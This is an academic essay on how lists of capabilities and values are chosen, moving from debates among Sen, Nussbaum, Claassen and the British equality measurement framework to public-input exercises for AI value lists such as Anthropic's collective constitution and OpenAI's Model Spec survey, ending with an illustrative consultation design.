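Finally, discussion improves judgement. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, explains Sen's argument. Seen from the earth, the sun and the moon look the same size, and an observer who does not know how far away they are will wrongly conclude that they are. Sen calls this a positional illusion and thinks people make similar mistakes about their own society, depending on whether they are rich or poor. They can correct some of these mistakes by listening to people in other positions.

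The premises about knowledge and discussion support using consultation only to inform a list, since a theorist who learned the same facts in another way could write the list herself. Only the premise about authority supports the stronger claim that consultation justifies a list. That authority belongs to everyone the list affects, and the hundred people who attend a workshop have no mandate from the rest. Their agreement is useful evidence, but it cannot justify a national list unless a body that answers to the whole population adopts the list.

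### The case for philosophical argument

Philosophers reply that people can agree on something unjust. If most people in a country think that women don't need to own property, a vote will leave property off the list of women's capabilities. Jansson notes that majorities have often made abhorrent decisions, and that people cannot identify them using a procedure that contains no standard for judging them. Nussbaum fears that democracies will ignore minority rights. Crocker does not share this fear, but even a democracy that usually respects minorities may fail one of them, and the people it fails need some protection.

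A fair discussion also requires participants to have certain capabilities already. A woman cannot take part as an equal if she cannot travel safely to the meeting, understand the information or disagree with her husband without fear. The organisers have to decide which of these capabilities matter before anyone has discussed the list.

Someone must also choose the procedure. In the 2001 Essentials of Life survey, the same answers produced a list of 3 to 18 items, depending on the inclusion rule. Participants could choose the rule themselves, but they would then need another rule for making that choice.

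### Claassen's defence of philosophical lists

Rutger Claassen combines these points in *Making Capability Lists* (2011), a defence of lists like Nussbaum's. He separates political objections, which deny that philosophers have the right to choose the list, from epistemological ones, which deny that they know enough to do so.

Claassen thinks the political objection misunderstands most philosophers who write lists. They are what he calls philosopher-citizens, who offer their lists to the public and try to persuade people to accept them, whereas critics imagine a philosopher-king who imposes a list because it is true. Only a democratic decision can make it legitimate to put a list into practice. Claassen concludes that the philosophical position respects democracy more than the democratic position does.

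On the question of knowledge, he accepts that different purposes require different lists, but points out that a philosopher could write a separate list for each. She can also make up for her limited experience by studying statistics, reports and public debates. He notes that a philosopher who ties her list closely to public debate may, ironically, attract more political criticism. This may be because she then appears to speak for the public.

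Claassen also argues that the democratic position itself needs philosophy, because its supporters must say what makes a discussion fair. If they say that participants must be equals, they have to specify in what respect, and a capability theorist would naturally answer in terms of capabilities. But theorists who choose those capabilities in advance do what they say only the public may do, while those who refuse to choose them abandon capabilities as the measure of equality where their theory most depends on it.

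The best reply is that a fair discussion requires only a few capabilities, such as physical safety, access to information and the ability to reason and speak. Accepting these leaves open whether play, religion or owning property belongs on the list. A democrat can therefore accept a short starting list from theorists, leave the other entries to the public, and let the public revise the starting list in later discussions.

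Sen also has an answer to the charge of contradiction. Robeyns (2019), in *Reply to my Critics*, suggests that his account of justice may be purely procedural. On this reading, Sen thinks participants have good reasons to measure advantage by capabilities but leaves even that decision to them. He can recommend a measure and let other people decide whether to use it without contradicting himself. But he still needs some account of fair discussion, so Claassen is right that the democratic position needs theory.

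The idea of the philosopher-citizen fits Claassen's own view better than Nussbaum's. Nussbaum wants constitutions to protect the central capabilities from temporary majorities, and Crocker complains that she would write her list into them directly instead of offering it to stimulate debate. Citizens might freely adopt such a constitution, but their children would find it hard to change. Claassen has shown that philosophers may propose lists without disrespecting anyone. But he also says that the public's decision is what makes a list legitimate in practice, so he has not shown that a good philosophical argument can replace that decision.

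### Whether Sen's procedure is neutral

Sen rejects a fixed list partly because people have different ideas of a good life. Jansson argues that Sen's procedure also favours one such idea. Sen wants people to examine their values in discussion and keep the ones they endorse on reflection. The aim is personal autonomy, which means living by values that one has examined and made one's own. The procedure assumes from the start that autonomy is valuable, instead of establishing this through discussion. Critical reflection and the other capabilities needed to take part therefore count as valuable before the discussion begins.

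A man may trust scripture, his grandmother or the village elders over his own judgment about what is worth having. A facilitator who asks him to examine his values and give his own reasons has already rejected this way of choosing values.

Sen could reply that autonomy in his sense favours no particular way of life. On a purely formal definition, a smoker is autonomous if, on reflection, she wants to want to smoke. Jansson answers that even this definition assumes that people ought to examine themselves. The definition also fits badly with Sen's worry about adaptive preferences. In the film *Life of Brian*, a prisoner praises the Romans who torture him, and he might well count as autonomous in this formal sense. To explain what is wrong with his preference, Sen has to consider the conditions that produced it, and this requires a view about which conditions are good for people.

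The complaint is about how people choose the list, so Sen and Nussbaum cannot answer it with their usual reminder that nobody has to take up a capability. A better reply is to admit that the procedure is not neutral and defend the value it relies on. Jansson thinks Sen could do this without making his approach less attractive. Every way of choosing a list assumes something, and this assumption is fairly modest. The man who trusts his elders can still come to the meeting, explain why he trusts them and persuade others that religion or tradition belongs on the list. He could not do that if a philosopher had already fixed the list. The complaint therefore defeats Sen's claim to neutrality but leaves most of the case for consultation intact. It also gives facilitators a reason to record "our elders should decide" as a view about the list, instead of pressing the man for a different answer.

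### Combining philosophical and public methods

In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, Byskov (2017) argues that the choice between philosophers and the public is too narrow. Byskov thinks the philosophical side overestimates how much theory the selection needs, while the democratic side can learn from the problems that philosophers raise. In Claassen's account, the philosopher consults the public and then recommends whatever she thinks best. Byskov would rather use philosophy to strengthen the public's own decisions.

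In later work he describes a method with three stages. Philosophers first draw up a list from theory. The public then discusses it and can criticise it, adapt it to local conditions or reject it. Finally, the two sides compare their lists and try to agree on one, with neither list taking priority. The process starts again as views and circumstances change.

This lets each side correct the other's mistakes, but the third stage may not produce an agreement. Byskov accepts this and regards imperfect compromises as progress. That attitude suits a long research programme better than an emergency. After a flood, officials may have to choose between basic shelter for everyone and better shelter for those in most need, and they cannot wait for another round. Equal priority also gives a handful of theorists as much influence as an entire population, which is hard to reconcile with people's authority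 over the standards applied to them.

*Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) examines how to justify a list to citizens who disagree about morality and religion. Nussbaum hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. The article discusses an objection by the legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar. Nussbaum presents her list as the correct result of moral reflection, but she also wants the public to specify it without favouring anyone's moral or religious doctrine. When citizens disagree about whether a policy is compatible with human dignity, letting the majority decide only shows what most people think, while applying a philosophical standard means the process is no longer neutral between doctrines.

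The article proposes letting participants contribute any moral principles they like, subject to two rules. Nobody may contribute weightier principles than anyone else, and the participants must revise or remove any principle that contradicts another. A principle has the most weight within a moral view if its justification does not depend on any other principle. People can often agree on which principles are fundamental to a view without accepting the view. An atheist, for example, can see that obedience to God is more basic to a believer's morality than a rule about food.

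The proposal treats participants as equals and does not require them to hide their deepest convictions. But it helps least when those convictions conflict, which is when people most need guidance. Suppose one participant's fundamental principle forbids all killing, and another's gives everyone control over their own death. They cannot both specify the capability for life in their own way. The second rule requires a change but does not by itself determine who must make it.

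### The British equality measurement framework

The trade union entry belonged to a list drawn up using both philosophical and public methods. The British government was preparing to open an Equality and Human Rights Commission, and an independent inquiry called the Equalities Review needed a way to measure inequality. Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard of the London School of Economics developed one with a steering group of academics, officials and the director of a women's rights charity.

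As Burchardt and Vizard (2007) explain in *Definition of equality and framework for measurement*, the group derived a core list from human rights treaties and then used public deliberation to supplement and refine it. The main sources were the two United Nations covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. Human rights experts, campaigners and others scrutinised the draft, which had ten domains:

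1. Life
2. Physical security
3. Health
4. Education
5. Standard of living
6. Productive and valued activities
7. Individual, family and social life
8. Participation, influence and voice
9. Identity, expression and self-respect
10. Legal security

Burchardt and Vizard preferred treaties to a philosopher's list because treaties come from international negotiations that are at least partly democratic. The choice also answered some critics who had told the Review that the capability approach lacked substance without a specific list. The Review had received 46 written responses that discussed the approach, and half were broadly critical.

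The research company Ipsos MORI ran the first consultation, with 99 people. Sixty members of the general public attended full-day workshops in London and Edinburgh. There were also groups of eight for lesbian, gay and bisexual people, people with mobility impairments, people from ethnic minorities, and teenagers. The other seven gave individual interviews: four Sikh, Muslim or Jewish people, two people with sensory impairments and one with dyslexia. Participants first said what a person needs to flourish, then saw a plain English version of the treaty-based list.

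Their own suggestions overlapped with much of the list. They also added creativity and intellectual fulfilment to education, which the draft had treated more as a means to other things. They further added doing things with other people, personal development, self-esteem and being able to hope for the future.

A second consultation, with 103 people, covered groups that the first had missed. Burchardt and Vizard (2009) report the results in *Developing an equality measurement framework*. The table lists some of the points each group raised.

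| Group | People | Examples of what they raised |
|---|---|---|
| Older people and carers | 32 | Companionship; doctors who do not blame everything on age; trade union membership |
| Parents and children | 27 | Enough space at home; pocket money; not being smacked |
| General public in Wales | 20 | Trusting one's neighbours; speaking the language of one's choice |
| Pakistani women | 10 | A decent job, but no obligation to work; control over their own spending |
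| Bangladeshi men | 6 | Health services that respect their culture; freedom from stigma |
| Transgender people | 4 | Privacy about their gender history; being cared for as well as caring |
| Young adults | 4 | Sleep; access to contraception; role models |

The consultation substantially changed the separate list for children. The researchers' first draft left out many entries from the adults' list, such as holidays and taking part in the local community. After hearing from children and parents, and comparing the draft with other frameworks, they restored nearly all of them, some with an age limit. Voting in elections was the only significant remaining omission.

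The Pakistani women's session provides some evidence for Claassen's view that theory can enrich public debate. In the open exercise, the women talked about crime, health, education, jobs and looking after their parents. After they saw the list, which emphasises individual freedom, they began to discuss problems at home. They wanted to make decisions without asking their husbands or in-laws, and to share the housework. The list may have suggested these answers, but the women went beyond agreeing with it by applying its general language to specific problems in their own lives.

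Another group, the Bangladeshi men, disagreed about who should have the last word. They thought it important to be involved in decisions, but some said they did not understand politics or technical subjects well enough and would leave major decisions to professionals. Researchers who take participants' authority seriously also have to take seriously the wish of some participants to defer to professionals.

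### What the consultation could not remove

Participants could add to the treaty-based core and change its wording, but not remove anything from it. Burchardt and Vizard argued that a short consultation with a small sample should not displace freedoms that the international community had already recognised. Under this rule, a lack of public support was not enough reason to drop the trade union entry.

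The second consultation supports their caution. Older people and carers mentioned trade union membership without prompting, so deleting the entry after the first round would have removed something that another group valued. This does not show that every entry in the treaties deserves its place. Governments negotiated those treaties, and some of the people the treaties cover had little influence on their governments.

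In *Developing and agreeing a capability list in the British context*, Vizard (2010) tested the list against larger surveys. The surveys broadly supported nine of the ten domains. The tenth, life, went untested because the surveys had no question about the right to life. These results are better evidence for the headings than for the individual entries, since someone can value productive activities without caring about trade unions.

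Burchardt and Vizard included participants' suggestions wherever they could, but the wording of the list became important when participants disagreed. Older people disputed whether protection from premature death ruled out euthanasia, and the revised list leaves the question open. Children said they should not be smacked, while some parents defended mild smacking. The proposed children's list protects them from "harmful punishment", which both sides could accept because it does not settle whether smacking is harmful. The 2009 report records both disputes, but readers could not learn of them from the lists alone.

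The British consultation therefore did more to inform the list than to justify it. The public had real influence over additions, as Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees did, but none over removals. Unlike Wolff and de-Shalit, Burchardt and Vizard stated this limit and gave a reason for it. They also recommended regular revision, perhaps every three years, and named groups to consult next, including Gypsies and Travellers and people with mental health problems.

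### Veto, revision or reporting both

Theorists and participants who disagree about an entry can give one side a veto, revise the list together or report both positions.

A theorist's veto over removing an entry is easiest to defend when the entry protects a minority or the discussion itself, because the people who would lose from its removal may be absent, outnumbered or afraid to speak. The organisers should announce the veto before the discussion starts and say which entries it covers, so that nobody mistakes a limited consultation for a free choice. A veto is much harder to defend when the theorist merely has different priorities. If a village is choosing goals for its own project and sees no value in relations with other species, a theorist has no good reason to insist on including them. The villagers should have the veto in that case, provided they do not use it against some of their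 own members.

Revision works best when the conflict comes from unclear wording or missing information. In the British consultation, parents and children did not understand the phrase "arbitrary denial of life", but they welcomed the idea once someone explained it. The proposed children's list refers instead to protection from "being killed or murdered". Revision is also appropriate when participants give a reason the theorists had not considered. However, revision takes time, and a facilitator who keeps going back to participants until they agree with her is in effect exercising a veto. Organisers can reduce this risk by fixing the number of rounds in advance and recording any changes the theorists make to their position.

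Researchers should report both positions when an informed disagreement persists and nobody has to act on it yet. A statistician can publish figures on inequality with and without the disputed entry, so that readers can see whether it changes the conclusion and by how much. Someone who has to make a single decision cannot do this. An equality commission can record that people disagree about euthanasia, but a parliament voting on an assisted dying bill has to decide, and its members have to defend their decision to the voters.

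## Eliciting a list of values for an AI system

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many questions that people disagree about, so the companies that build them have to decide how the assistants should respond. Some companies write these decisions down in a value list, a set of values or principles meant to guide the system's behaviour. Anthropic calls its list for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its list the Model Spec.

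Developers use lists of values to train AI systems. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known method, Constitutional AI. A model first learns from answers revised to fit excerpts from the list, then from automated feedback based on the list. Under older methods, developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and nobody writes down the values behind those choices. People can read and dispute a written list, and ask who chose its entries and how.

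Few writers connect capabilities with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers aligning AI with people's objective interests, and suggests measuring these by capabilities because such measures have won some support across cultures. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) draws on Nussbaum's ten capabilities. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) uses capabilities to model how AI systems benefit people, and notes that the approach has had limited influence in AI ethics. These works use the idea of capability or an existing list. The methods for choosing a list have received less attention, although anyone who asks the public which values an AI system should have has to take the same steps.

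### Early exercises and what followed

In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and published the result in its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Huang, Siddarth and colleagues explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own once they had cast at least 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training on a constitution could not achieve.

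Everyone therefore judged other people's statements before writing any, the reverse of Clark's order. The researchers had tried starting without examples, but people were confused and made irrelevant proposals, so the researchers wrote 21 statements to start with. They doubt these affected the outcome much. The format collected votes but not reasons, so two people could agree with a statement with quite different purposes in mind.

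To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees, multiplied by the share of the second. With 90% support in one group and 80% in the other, the score is

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

and the statement narrowly fails, because the effective cut-off was 0.723. The size of the groups makes no difference, so a large group cannot outvote a small one, as Kwanonqaba could outvote Khubus under the pooled 95% rule.

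However, these groups were defined by how people voted rather than by their situation, so a religious or ethnic minority whose members were spread across both groups would get no special protection. The researchers could not check for this by race because the survey company did not track it. They also based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, and took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 as well. This made the two lists easier to compare in training, but it meant that the number of public ideas included depended on the length of the company's list.

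The researchers then trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, paid more attention to the values behind people's opinions. A language model interviewed participants about their values in particular situations, and participants judged which values were wiser, producing a "moral graph". According to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. About 89% felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody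 had defined these women as experts, whereas Wolff and de-Shalit had to choose people with relevant experience in advance. But three requests are too few to produce a list of values for a general assistant. A third project from this period, STELA, used focus groups.

Later work has extended these methods or used their results. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), from the institute behind the moral graph, is about aligning institutions as well as AI. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used the 75 clauses of the public constitution to judge models trained on different groups of raters. The model trained on a panel chosen to match US adults came first, ahead of one trained on the full pool. This is a sensible use of a public list, but another AI model did the judging, and the clauses were more than two years old.

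### Ranking answers for OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Its stated purpose was to compare people's views with the Model Spec and propose changes where the two differed. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 requests to an assistant on subjects where the best answer is open to dispute, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

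This is close to Baderin's proposal to ask the public about cases and leave the principles to others. Someone then has to turn judgements about cases into rules, and OpenAI tried two ways to do this. In the automated version, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they would bring the Model Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other version, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated version missed. But a researcher cannot read everything once many more people take part.

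To find the disagreements, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably overstates support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which likely affected how it interpreted the document. Where the text was vague, the model may have ranked answers by what people tend to like.

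OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular people, although participants supported both. There was a reasonable case for caution, because participants judged single conversations, and a tailored political message that looks harmless in one conversation could be dangerous if a campaign sent millions. But OpenAI never showed its final proposals to the people who ranked the answers, so nobody knows whether they would have thought the rules reflected their views. In March 2026, the company said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

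The same study also collected criteria for good answers, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues later published in *CoVal* (2026). After ranking the answers to a request, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and rate others. For a question about universal basic income, for example, one criterion was that the model should cite real trials. Such criteria are more specific than a list of general values, and they show why people preferred an answer. However, participants saw the ready-made criteria first, and Hitzig and colleagues accept that this may have anchored their responses.

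They published the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, about 15 per request, including ones that conflict. To score an answer, the researchers take each criterion it satisfies and multiply the average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives extra raters less and less influence. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore contributes

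5 × ⁴√16 = 10

which is exactly what a criterion contributes if one person wrote it and rated it 10. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote, so a single enthusiast can count as much as 16 moderate supporters. This gives unusual concerns a place, but it does not show whether anyone shares them.

The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample. One of their examples is a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the assistant should stay neutral, express no personal opinions, and affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These requirements are hard to satisfy together, and a parent with traditional religious beliefs would not regard the affirmation as neutral. The full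 version is the better starting point for a value list because readers can see the disagreement.

A follow-up with 982 people tested the criteria on new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's averaged ranking on about three-quarters of the comparisons. A list that describes a group fairly well can therefore still be a poor guide to what an individual user wants.

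### Interviewing users and surveying the public

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed about AI by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Researchers set the questions and goals, and Claude then drafted the interview guide, according to Anthropic's description of the tool.

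The interviewer first asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The interviewer then asked what realising this vision would make possible, and later whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what the person valued. The first follow-up question worked much as it had for Clark, revealing that many people who began with productivity at work wanted something else. For example, a Colombian office worker valued efficiency because it had let them cook with a parent one evening instead of finishing tasks.

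| What people mainly wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Better, more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solutions to society's problems | 9.4% |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

This exercise came closest to a capability study, because it asked what people wanted to do and be. It also asked tens of thousands of people, in their own language, why they valued something, which capability researchers could not feasibly do before AI could conduct interviews.

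Even with a large sample, the percentages are not a ranking of values. Claude sorted each person's hopes into one main category, so someone who wanted both free time and learning counted for only one of them. Concerns could fall into several categories, and people had 2.3 on average. Some concerns also conflict. Nearly 12% of people worried that AI is too restricted, and nearly 11% that it is too agreeable, so a rule telling the assistant to defer more to users might reassure the first group and alarm the second. The study had no rule for deciding which values to include when they conflict, because it was not meant to produce a list of values. Anthropic said the interviews inform how it builds Claude and described further research, but did not report any change to Claude's constitution.

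The interviews also left out everyone who does not use Claude. For a separate survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who never use AI. Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17 and rated their worry about 20 possible harms. Curing diseases was the most popular hope, chosen by 48%, and job loss was the most common worry, at 64%. The survey was representative and can be repeated to track changes, but it used fixed lists, so it could not reveal hopes or fears that its designers had missed. The most relevant finding for a value list may be that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

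### Principles from people's written reasons

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, built a value list from reasons that people had already written down. They illustrate the need for reasons with a nonsense request, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A rater preferred the longer of two replies because the other asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which the rater thought was dismissive. Someone who saw only the rater's choice might conclude that people like detailed answers.

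They used both raters' explanations of why they preferred one answer to another and a survey in which people described, before using any model, how AI should behave. The two sources yielded quite different values.

| Theme | Explanations of choices | General statements |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

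Raters seldom mentioned safety or fairness, probably because the answers they rated were already fairly safe and fair. Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees did not mention food for a similar reason. A developer who learns only from reactions to existing answers could therefore leave out the values those answers already reflect, and a later model's answers might not reflect them.

A language model rewrote the reasons and statements as principles, grouped similar ones and summarised each group. For the general statements, Bell and colleagues used a grouping method designed to keep the views of smaller groups represented. But at the last step they kept only five principles from this source, choosing the groups whose statements were most alike. Similar wording is a poor measure of support, because forty people who ask for fairness in different ways may form a looser group than three who all ask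 the assistant to be friendly. A minority view that survived the grouping can also be lost at this step. Bell and colleagues say that these similarity scores are not valid expressions of support, and that people should discuss and ratify the list before anyone uses it.

They tested the list by comparing it with one inferred from raters' choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated principles from the two lists one at a time, and their ratings mostly did not differ significantly between the lists. Letting people judge complete lists is useful because each entry can seem fine while the list neglects something important. The comparison does not show how much the written reasons helped, because the new list also contained the general statements. All 70 comments that mentioned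 safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, and those themes came mainly from the statements.

Finally, Bell and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each list and gave both versions 100 hostile or dangerous prompts. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 11% of the answers from the version trained on the new list and 37% of those from the other. The two did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and bias. However, the researchers coded the answers themselves, and fewer harmful suggestions do not establish that the model follows each principle as its contributors intended. Capability researchers have no equivalent of this experiment, since they cannot govern the same country by two different lists at once and compare the results.

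### Adaptation, pressure and wording

None of these exercises directly tested whether people had lowered their standards to fit the AI products they knew, as Clark and Qizilbash tried to test for housing and schooling. The most relevant evidence comes from the YouGov survey, in which 46% of people who use AI at work every day worried about becoming unable to think for themselves, compared with 62% of those who never use it at work. About a third of the people who were not worried said that losing access to AI would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with a fifth of those who were worried.

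Heavy users may have got used to depending on AI, they may know from experience that it has not harmed them, or they may always have been more relaxed about new technology. Anthropic thinks the outlook of early adopters probably explains why the heaviest users worry less in general. Interviewing people before and after they start using AI would help to separate these explanations, as with the South African shack dwellers.

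One student in Japan felt that Claude was drawing the line between them, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

The effect of pressure on people's answers is easier to test. People who tell Claude their hopes for AI know that its maker will read the answers, so they may be polite, much as Alkire's participants may have praised projects that Oxfam was funding. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to a human interviewer or another company's model, ask half of them about concerns first, and compare the answers.

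Wording can especially distort support for abstract principles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that most people will agree that AI should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy" without having a considered view. It suggests testing whether people equally endorse equivalent statements, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". This check is useful, but statements that seem equivalent may differ in meaning. Some people would not call an assistant honest if it refused to answer, even though it deceived nobody, so they could consistently support one statement more than the other.

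### Who could overrule the public

The exercises differ most in how they moved from answers to a list, and in who could reject the result.

| Exercise | Asked why? | Open or closed questions | Inclusion rule | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No | Votes, then own statements | Agreement across opinion groups | The research team |
| OpenAI | Yes | Rankings and given criteria, then own criteria | No fixed rule | Internal review |
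| Anthropic, interviews | Yes | Open | None | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, survey | No | Closed | None | Anthropic |
| Bell and colleagues | Used existing reasons | Open | Predicting choices; similarity of statements | Left to future ratification |

In every exercise that could have affected a company's product, the company kept control. Burchardt and Vizard also limited what their participants could change, but they said which entries were protected and why. OpenAI said only that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to succeed.

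Beltoft and colleagues propose a procedure for AI models that a country develops for its own public, with Denmark as their example. Citizens propose and dispute provisions, and a committee of developers and citizens decides. Each provision is classed as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. A contested provision keeps a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a record of who supports it and why. The committee drafts both, so that the losing side does not end up with a worse text. Recording minority wordings would have helped readers of the British equality list, whose wording hid disputes about euthanasia and smacking.

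They tested the procedure only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. When developers held half the seats, the procedure withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens were acting in bad faith. With three-quarters of the seats held by developers, it withstood almost any attack, and with a quarter, it failed under heavy attack. But the simulation assumed that every developer acts in good faith, so giving developers more seats was bound to help. If developers acted in bad faith instead, giving citizens more seats would help in the same model. The simulation is more informative about workload. Even with no bad actors, the committee could not keep up, and an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end.

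### An illustrative design

The following design for a general assistant is illustrative and untested, and its numbers are starting points. It is meant to revise the assistant's default behaviour where law and safety leave room for choice, such as how bluntly to disagree with a user or when to give its own opinion. The developer first publishes the entries it will not change, such as a ban on helping to build weapons, with its reasons.

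Participants come from four countries with different languages and incomes, for example Brazil, Germany, India and Nigeria. Users and non-users of AI assistants form separate groups in each country, which makes eight groups.

| Stage | People | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 80 (10 per group) | Say what good help is, and why |
| Discussions | 64 (8 per group) | Debate a draft list; vote in private before and after |
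| Survey | 2,400 (300 per group) | Judge cases, then proposed entries |
| Model test | 400 (50 per group) | Compare answers from models trained on the old and new lists |
| Revision | The 64 discussants | Comment on disputed entries and proposed changes |

The interviews begin without mentioning AI. The interviewer asks people to describe someone whose help or advice they relied on, and to say what that person did well or badly. People who don't use AI can answer this as easily as those who do, and nobody has to start from the products they know. The interviewer then asks which of these things an AI assistant should also do, what it should do differently, and why. When an answer names a means to something else, such as speed, the interviewer asks why again.

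In the survey, people first judge pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as whether the assistant points out a flaw in the user's plan. Half of the people then see one wording of the proposed entries and half see another. Everyone also sees a dummy entry, such as "The assistant should always agree with the user". Finally, people answer questions about how long and how often they have used AI.

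An entry joins the common list if at least 70% of every group supports it. The margin of sampling error for a group of 300 is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.052

or about five points. Eight groups give chance eight opportunities to reject an entry. If true support were 75% everywhere, at least one group would still come out below 70% about 15% of the time. An entry that misses by less than five points therefore goes to the revision round. One that misses by more becomes contested and keeps its minority wording, so a group of 300 can stop others from presenting an entry as common ground but cannot delete it. The researchers publish each group's figures and report what thresholds of 60% and 80% would have changed.

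Before the revision round, the developer trains a model on the draft list. Participants compare its answers with the current model's, without knowing which is which, and say whether the answers match their understanding of the entries. For example, an entry on "respecting users' choices" might make the model stay silent about obvious dangers, and the discussants can then reword it.

A panel of 16, with two members drawn by lot from each group, makes the final decision after one round of revision. The developer can overrule the panel only to protect the entries it named at the start, and must publish its reasons. The exercise involves fewer than 3,000 people, about three times as many as OpenAI's. It would still miss minorities within each country unless the organisers gave them their own groups, and each new group makes it harder to agree on a common list.

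### Where the transfer is weak

The people affected by a general assistant live almost everywhere, and no parliament or council answers to all of them. Burchardt and Vizard's list was for one country, whose government could adopt it and whose voters could remove that government. Gathering views from four countries, or even from the 159 in Anthropic's interviews, cannot give a company a comparable mandate. National models like the one Beltoft and colleagues have in mind would reduce the problem, but they would not help people who use a foreign company's assistant. People who never use an assistant may still receive a manipulative message that an assistant wrote, so they have a stake in what it agrees to write, but a survey of users will not include their views.

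Including too much is riskier on a list of values for an assistant than on a list of capabilities, which is a reason to demand broader support before including a value. People can ignore an opportunity they do not want, such as the opportunity to practise a religion. But a value guides how the assistant behaves, so if a list wrongly tells it to encourage religious practice, everyone who talks to it has to deal with the result. Values can also require opposite things in the same conversation. A government can often expand education and leisure together, but an assistant asked to settle a moral argument either gives an opinion or does not. Letting users change the defaults restores some of the freedom that capability theorists wanted to protect, though many people will never change them, and users cannot waive protections for other people.

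The third weakness is that an AI system can change the values it is supposed to reflect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction with AI, so a list based on one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explicitly connects this problem to Sen and Nussbaum, arguing that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as helping someone flourish. Poverty can also lower people's expectations, but AI adds a conflict of interest, because the company that writes the questionnaire may also profit when users grow attached to its assistant.

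Companies could measure this effect with an experiment that poverty researchers could not ethically run. They could randomly give new users assistants with different harmless defaults, such as more or less willingness to disagree, and ask all of them the same questions about what makes help good, before they start and six months later. If each group's answers move towards the way its own assistant behaves, later surveys of users will partly reflect the developer's earlier choices.
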